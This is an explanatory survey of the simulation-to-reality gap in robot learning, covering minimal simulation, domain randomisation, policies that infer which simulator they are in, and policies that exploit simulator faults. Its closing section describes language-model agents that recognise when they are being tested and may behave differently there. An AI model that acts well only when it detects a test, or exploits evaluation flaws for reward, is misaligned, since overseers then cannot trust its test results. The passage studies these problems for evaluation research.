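Buckingham and Bongard's *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior* distinguishes proactive methods, which make controllers more robust before they reach the robot, from retroactive ones, which use data from the robot to improve the next transfer. Minimal simulation is proactive, and the Paris and Cornell methods are retroactive.

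| | Minimal simulation | Transferability approach | Corrected simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | Which interactions are enough for the task, and how wrong the model may be | Which features of a behaviour reveal a bad simulation | Which parts of the simulator may be wrong |
| Robot tests during evolution | None | About ten in the walking experiment | About 4 to 20 in the Cornell experiments |
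| What the simulator must do | Vary everything untrustworthy between trials | Be accurate for at least some good controllers | Be adjustable enough to match the robot |
| Errors that selection can still exploit | Those that every version shares | Those in behaviours that resemble well-simulated ones | Those that no available setting can correct |

In the earlier example, simulated sensors cannot detect a wall from one angle. A minimal simulation can address this fault only if the designer suspects it, or happens to vary it, before evolution starts. The transferability approach does not require anyone to suspect it. Once a controller that pushes against the wall has run on the robot, the model predicts a high disparity for similar behaviour. But such a controller has to be among the few tested on the robot. If most of the population already pushes against the wall, the candidate chosen for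 testing because it differs most from the rest may be one that avoids the wall.

In the Cornell loop, the same robot test would produce readings that the simulator cannot reproduce. Refitting can remove the fault if the shape of the wall is adjustable. If only the sensitivity of the sensors is adjustable, the best fit may make them too sensitive everywhere, which fits the new readings but causes errors elsewhere.

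Both retroactive methods also depend on the robot staying much the same while evolution continues. If bodies evolve along with controllers, measurements from one robot may not apply well to the next, and somebody has to build each new body before testing it. Jakobi's method avoids building every body for testing, but its designer would need a model that holds for all the bodies evolution might produce.

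Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tried three physics engines and found that none was notably more accurate than the others and none closed the gap. They doubt that any simulator will be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to make transfer easy, so they want simulators that estimate how far their own predictions can be trusted. One way would be to run each behaviour many times with different values for friction and other settings, and treat a wide spread of scores as a warning. The variation is much like Jakobi's, but it is used to measure the gap instead of masking it. It has the same weakness as Jakobi's method, because an error present in every version produces no spread.

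Another method from Mouret's group chooses the controller only once the real robot is available. Evolution first produces thousands of different gaits for an undamaged six-legged robot in simulation, and the researchers then search for one that works on the real robot. They damaged the real robot in several ways, which made the gap much wider than usual, and still found good gaits within about a dozen tests.

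Noise remained a practical choice when the physics was hard to model. Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, evolved controllers for up to ten small boats in open water. They measured how one boat responded to its motors but left out fluid dynamics. Instead, they added sensor errors and water currents, and varied the boats' top speed and other properties from trial to trial. For each of four tasks, such as gathering or spreading out, they tested three controllers three times each on the water, and the boats performed about as well as in simulation. The boats navigated by GPS and compass and updated their commands ten times a second, so they could probably correct most errors in the motion model before these added up.

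## Domain randomisation and optimizers that can recognise the simulator

Two years after the boat experiments, researchers in deep reinforcement learning were also training across many randomly varied versions of a simulator, which they call domain randomisation. Deep reinforcement learning trains a large neural network by trial and error, changing its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Researchers in this field call the network a policy, which does the same job as a controller, and they call a trial an episode.

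### Random textures and random physics

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each simulated image, they gave every surface a new plain colour, gradient or check pattern, changed the lights, added up to ten distracting objects, and placed the camera at random within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm. They did not try to make the surfaces realistic. They reasoned that with enough variation, reality might look to the network like "just another variation". They trained the network on labelled images instead of rewards, but others soon applied the idea to policies.

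On 480 real photographs, the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. When Tobin and colleagues left distracting objects out of training, the error on real images containing such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

Jakobi's gantry simulation had used much the same method twenty years earlier, with made-up brightness values and a randomly tilted camera. Tobin and colleagues varied everything except the object's shape and size and the height of the table, so these features were in effect a base set.

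Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied the physics instead. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. At the start of each episode, the program drew new values for 95 quantities, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Most of them stayed fixed until the episode ended. A part could have between a quarter and four times its normal mass, and a joint between a fifth and twenty times its normal damping.

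They also trained the same kind of network with and without randomisation, a comparison missing from Jakobi's tests. On the real arm, the network trained with randomisation succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, and the one trained without it succeeded in none of 10. If randomisation made no difference, all eight successes would go to the randomised network only about once in 650 times. This calculation accounts for chance variation between trials but not between training runs.

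### The training objective in Jakobi's terms

Let μ be a list of settings for the simulator, ρ the distribution from which the program draws them, and R(π, μ) the total reward that policy π collects on average in a simulator with those settings. Domain randomisation looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[R(π, μ)], with μ drawn from ρ

E is the expected value, or long-run average. A policy that collects 90 in half of the simulators and 40 in the other half has J = 65.

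In Jakobi's terms, μ contains the base set aspects and the implementation aspects of one trial, and ρ is the variation the designer has chosen. J is the average that a ten-trial evaluation roughly estimates.

Unlike Jakobi's method, the formula does not require a controller to be reliably fit, so a valuable enough exploit can still produce the best average. The choice of reward can limit this. In the pushing task, the policy received −1 for each step when the puck was not at the target and 0 for each step when it was. An exploit could therefore raise the reward only by getting the puck there sooner or more often. The fifth step of Jakobi's 1998 guide serves a similar purpose.

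Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, note that most researchers change the physics once per episode, "without a rigorous theoretical justification". They give a practical reason for not changing it at every step. If simulated cubes in a stack kept changing size, they would lose contact or overlap, and the stack would move on its own. Jakobi avoided changing values at every step because a controller can come to rely on the average of a value that keeps changing.

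Jakobi began by choosing a few interactions that were enough for the task, then wrote a small program that modelled only those. Peng and colleagues instead started with a general physics engine and varied a large share of its settings. This saves the designer from deciding in advance which features matter, which can be hard to guess. When they kept the time between commands fixed during training, success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29%. Fixing the masses of the arm's parts, which might seem more important, lowered it only to 64%.

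Mass, friction and damping are real properties with uncertain values, so varying them mainly makes a policy base set robust. The engine still calculates contact between objects by the same method in every episode, and the arm's parts never bend. In Jakobi's terms, these are implementation aspects. Nobody has varied them, so a policy can depend on them without losing any reward. Randomising nearly every setting of an engine can therefore leave important differences between the engine and the world unvaried.

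Muratore and colleagues recommend finding the essential settings first, partly because the computation needed to average over simulators rises steeply with the number of settings. This is closer to Jakobi's advice, although he chose what to model as well as what to vary.

### Whether the later researchers drew on Jakobi

Tobin and colleagues (54 references) and Peng and colleagues (40 references) cite neither Jakobi nor Brooks. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019; 123 references), the best-known later work on domain randomisation from the same laboratory, OpenAI, also cites neither. Someone there may have read Jakobi, but nothing in the papers suggests that they built on his work. The papers cite more recent predecessors, such as Sadeghi and Levine's experiments with a drone trained on randomly rendered corridors.

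Later writers have connected this work to domain randomisation. Carvalho and Nolfi cite the 1995 Khepera experiment alongside Sadeghi and Levine. Muratore and colleagues credit both Brooks and Jakobi, and reject the common belief that domain randomisation began with deep learning. In their view, the main difference is that recent methods change the simulator's parameters directly. This distinguishes recent methods from the 1995 experiment, which only added noise to sensors and motors, but not from Jakobi's 1997 T-maze program, which drew new corridor widths, wheel errors and sensor ranges for every trial.

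### A robot hand with automatically widened ranges

Akkaya and colleagues trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. In an earlier project with a plain block, the laboratory had spent months adjusting the ranges by hand and checking the results on the robot. This time a program set the ranges during training, by a method they called automatic domain randomisation:

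1. Start with a single simulator based on measurements of the real robot, so that every range has zero width.
2. Pick one setting, such as the size of the cube, and fix it at the upper or lower end of its range. Draw all other settings at random from their ranges.
3. Count how many moves the policy completes, and average the counts once there are enough of them.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end of the range outwards by a small step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.
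5. Keep training the policy on simulators drawn from the current ranges, and repeat.

By the end, the simulated cube ranged from 49 to 66 mm and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s², although the real hand would encounter only one value of each. In effect, the method keeps increasing the variation for as long as the policy can handle it. It does not use the real robot after the first measurements, so it cannot be used to determine how much variation the robot requires.

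To compare ways of setting the ranges, the researchers used the simpler task of turning a block to one target position after another, up to 50 times in a row. They tested each policy ten times on the real hand:

| How the ranges were set | Training time | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
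| Automatically | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatically | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |

The two policies that trained for 13.8 days differed only in their randomisation ranges. The one with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation, where the test used those same ranges, but about five times worse on the real hand. Akkaya and colleagues attribute this to changes in both the robot and the simulator since the ranges were set. The policy's simulated score did not reveal that its randomisation was inadequate for the real hand. Another policy, trained for longer on more computers and with still wider automatic ranges, averaged 32 successes on the real hand, but the extra training may account for some of the improvement.

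They also saw that the method cannot vary an effect that the simulator leaves out. As a partial remedy, they used a second network with random weights to disturb the hand's movements and push the cube around. They drew new weights for each episode, so the disturbances were arbitrary but consistent within it. To their surprise, this worked better in simulated tests than training an opponent to make the disturbances as difficult as possible. With his three schemes for producing camera readings, Jakobi similarly varied the rule that produced the values as well as the values themselves.

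### Policies that infer which simulator they are in

Jakobi's argument that implementation aspects are easier to ignore than to use relied on the optimizer being weak. The networks in his T-maze run had ten neurons, and selection used only one number per evaluation. The pushing policy had about 131,000 parameters in its memory layer alone, and the training method calculated how to change each of them to raise the expected reward. It needed roughly a million episodes, fewer than the three million trials in the T-maze run. The Rubik's cube policy was much larger and trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, roughly 9,000 times as much as the T-maze networks.

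Both policies also had memory, so they could use what had happened earlier in an episode. A policy with memory can test how heavy or slippery an object is and then handle it accordingly, while one without memory needs one way of responding that works in every simulator. On the real arm, the policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, compared with 67% of 12 for the one without. With so few trials, that difference could be chance, but the policy with memory also did better in simulation.

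The evidence from the robot hand is more direct. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy took about 1.6 seconds longer to turn the cube over the first time than on later turns, which took about four seconds each. When the researchers erased its memory after the tenth turn, the next turn was slow again. When they kept the memory but changed the physics, the policy slowed down and dropped the cube more often, probably because it was still acting on what it had inferred about the old physics.

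They then trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory alone whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of an episode, but after a few seconds more than 80% were correct. For the cube's mass, only 50 to 60% were correct, perhaps because mass made less difference to the task. The policy had learned to record the cube's size, without being trained specifically to do so, because this helped it earn rewards.

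Wider randomisation went together with better inference. For four policies trained on the block with increasingly wide ranges, the separate network judged the block's size correctly in 68%, 75%, 79% and 83% of cases. The policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so the widening may not be the only cause. Still, Akkaya and colleagues had predicted this pattern, arguing that a network facing enough different simulators cannot store a separate solution for each and has to learn a general way of adapting. Brooks had hoped for much the same effect in 1991.

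For some sets of simulators, memory is necessary. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers sets of systems that a controller with memory can stabilise but no fixed linear controller without memory can. As an invented example, suppose a robot's lean doubles at every step unless its motor corrects it, and in half of the simulators the motor runs backwards. If the lean is x and the motor command is u, the next lean is 2x + u with a normal motor and 2x − u with a backward one. A controller that always uses u = −kx produces a next lean of (2 − k)x or (2 + k)x. For the lean to shrink in both cases, k would have to be between 1 and 3 and also between −3 and −1, which is impossible.

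A controller with memory can start with u = −2x. If the motor is normal, the lean drops to zero. If the motor runs backwards, the lean grows to 4x, so the controller can detect the reversal and bring the lean to zero on the next step with u = 8x.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the real world is one of M simulators, that the policy does not know which, and that it can get from any state to any other reasonably quickly. They compare the policy with the best average reward across all M simulators to one designed for the real world. Over an episode of H steps, the reward lost by not knowing which simulator is the real world grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step about halves when the episode is four times as long. If the policy has no memory, the loss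 per step may not shrink at all.

When the simulators are clearly different, the proof uses a policy that first tries the actions that best distinguish them. It rules out the simulators that do not match what it observes, then acts as well as possible for the one that is left. If this policy loses at most C in any simulator, its losses across all M simulators total at most M × C. The policy with the best average cannot have a larger total, so it loses at most M × C in the real world.

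This constructed policy is a conditional strategy. Jakobi had hoped such strategies would be too hard to evolve, but Chen and colleagues rely on one to show that transfer will succeed.

### Recognising the cube and recognising the simulator

Inferring which version of the environment it is in helps a policy transfer if the inferred property exists in reality. A real cube has a size and a weight, so a policy that learns to infer them in simulation can do the same on the robot.

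The same ability defeats randomisation when the inferred property reveals that the policy is running in a simulator. For example, suppose a contact-calculation error in half of the training simulators gives a robot's feet too much grip when two of them land together. A policy with memory can stamp twice at the start to test for the extra grip, then use a fast gait if it finds it and a careful one if it does not. It scores higher than a policy that always walks carefully, just as the conditional strategy in the earlier example beat the honest one.

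On the real robot, a springy floor might produce readings like those from the simulators with the extra grip, and the robot would then switch to the fast gait and fall. Chen and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the real world is one of the simulators, which is not true here.

Optimizers can also find such strategies more easily when the policy has memory. A policy that already infers the cube's size from how it moves may need only a small change to infer other things about the simulator.

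In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025), Wei, Agarwal and colleagues trained policies to push an object by imitating demonstrations, some recorded in simulation and some on a real robot. They examined the insides of the trained networks and found that the policies that performed well had learned to tell simulated scenes from real ones. Some visible difference between the two improved performance on the real robot.

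A likely reason is that the simulated object moves a little differently from the real one, so the best action differs, and a policy that can distinguish the two scenes can choose the right action for each. These policies were trained partly on real data, unlike Jakobi's controllers and the robot hand's policy. Without real examples, a policy can learn to tell simulators apart but has no direct way to learn what reality looks like.

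The ability to infer the environment did no harm here and apparently helped. But it makes simulated tests less informative, because a policy that acts differently in simulation and reality may do well in one and badly in the other. The robot hand and the pushing policies are the clearest observed cases of policies that infer their environment, and in both the inference served the intended task. Neither case involved a policy that detected a fault in the simulator, exploited it and behaved well otherwise.

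### Faults that every version of the simulator shares

A policy can exploit a fault that is present in every episode without recognising the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* warns that policies can score very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases". It lists many features that usually stay the same when researchers vary the settings of a physics engine. For example, simulated robots rarely have parts that bend or a battery whose voltage drops when several motors draw current at once. Simplified contact calculations can also produce forces that no real contact would.

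*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports tests of walking policies on a simulated humanoid with slightly elastic joints. One policy had trained with rigid joints and standard randomisation of masses and similar properties. It walked well in ordinary simulated tests, but its speed fell to zero when the joints were elastic. A policy trained with disturbances to its joint torques still walked at 0.36 metres per second, less than half the intended speed. The first policy evidently depended on rigid joints, and more variation in mass would not have discouraged this.

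In a milder case on a real robot, *HuMBLE* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk in a randomised simulator, but its ankles were far too stiff on the hardware. The developers responded by also making the simulated ground uneven. Stiff ankles may not have hurt performance on a flat floor, much as a blind side did not hurt the 1995 Khepera's performance on its closed circuit. The developers did not discover what they had failed to vary until they ran the policy on the robot.

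Using several engines can address faults that all versions of a single engine share. *PolySim* (2025) trains humanoid policies in more than one physics simulator and tests them in one they have not encountered. This varies the contact calculations themselves, which changing a single engine's settings does not. The engines may still share simplifications, such as rigid bodies, and a policy with memory might learn to tell the engines apart.

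The most detailed recent account of exploitation, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), examines learned simulators of a four-legged robot. These are neural networks trained on recordings of the robot to predict what it will do next, and policies are trained inside them instead of in a simulator with programmed physics. The networks predicted new recordings accurately, but policies trained in them fell over in all 80 test episodes in an ordinary physics simulator, compared with at most 0.2% of episodes in the learned simulators.

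The difference comes from the recordings. None of their 10,000 rows contained a fall, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Training then led the policies to movements about seven times as far from the recordings as those of a policy that worked, and there the simulators wrongly predicted that the robot would stay upright.

Jakobi's eight-legged robot also evolved in a simulation that was accurate only for good walking, but he had made sure that bad walking scored poorly. The learned simulators had no such safeguard and rewarded failures as if they were successes.

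None of these cases shows a policy exploiting a fault in a physics engine to earn undeserved rewards despite randomisation. The humanoid with rigid joints and the one with stiff ankles depended on features that the training had not varied, but they may have gained little from them. The policies in the learned simulators did exploit faults, though the account does not address whether randomisation would have prevented it. Muratore and colleagues mention agents that learned to exploit a physics engine in a simulation-only study, so such exploitation is well established. It is much less clear how often it persists when the simulator's settings are randomised widely.

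### Language models that recognise a test

A related problem has appeared with language models that work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. Recent system cards, which AI companies publish about new models, and reports from the UK AI Security Institute describe models that more often show signs of recognising when they are being tested. As with Jakobi's robots, a model's behaviour may depend on features that only the test has. For example, an invented office with three employees and a password lying in an obvious place might be enough to reveal the test. Good behaviour there would be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Varying the names and the office would not remove the clue if testers always left out the password's owner.

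The two cases differ in how the dependence arises. Jakobi's robots had no concept of a test. A T-maze network could come to rely on the false wall behind it only if selection had rewarded this over many generations in a simulator with that wall. A language model has learned from text what tests are and how people design them, so it may recognise a kind of test that it never met in training. Recognising a test may not necessarily change what the model does, so testers have to check by comparing its behaviour in versions of the same task that look more and less like a test.
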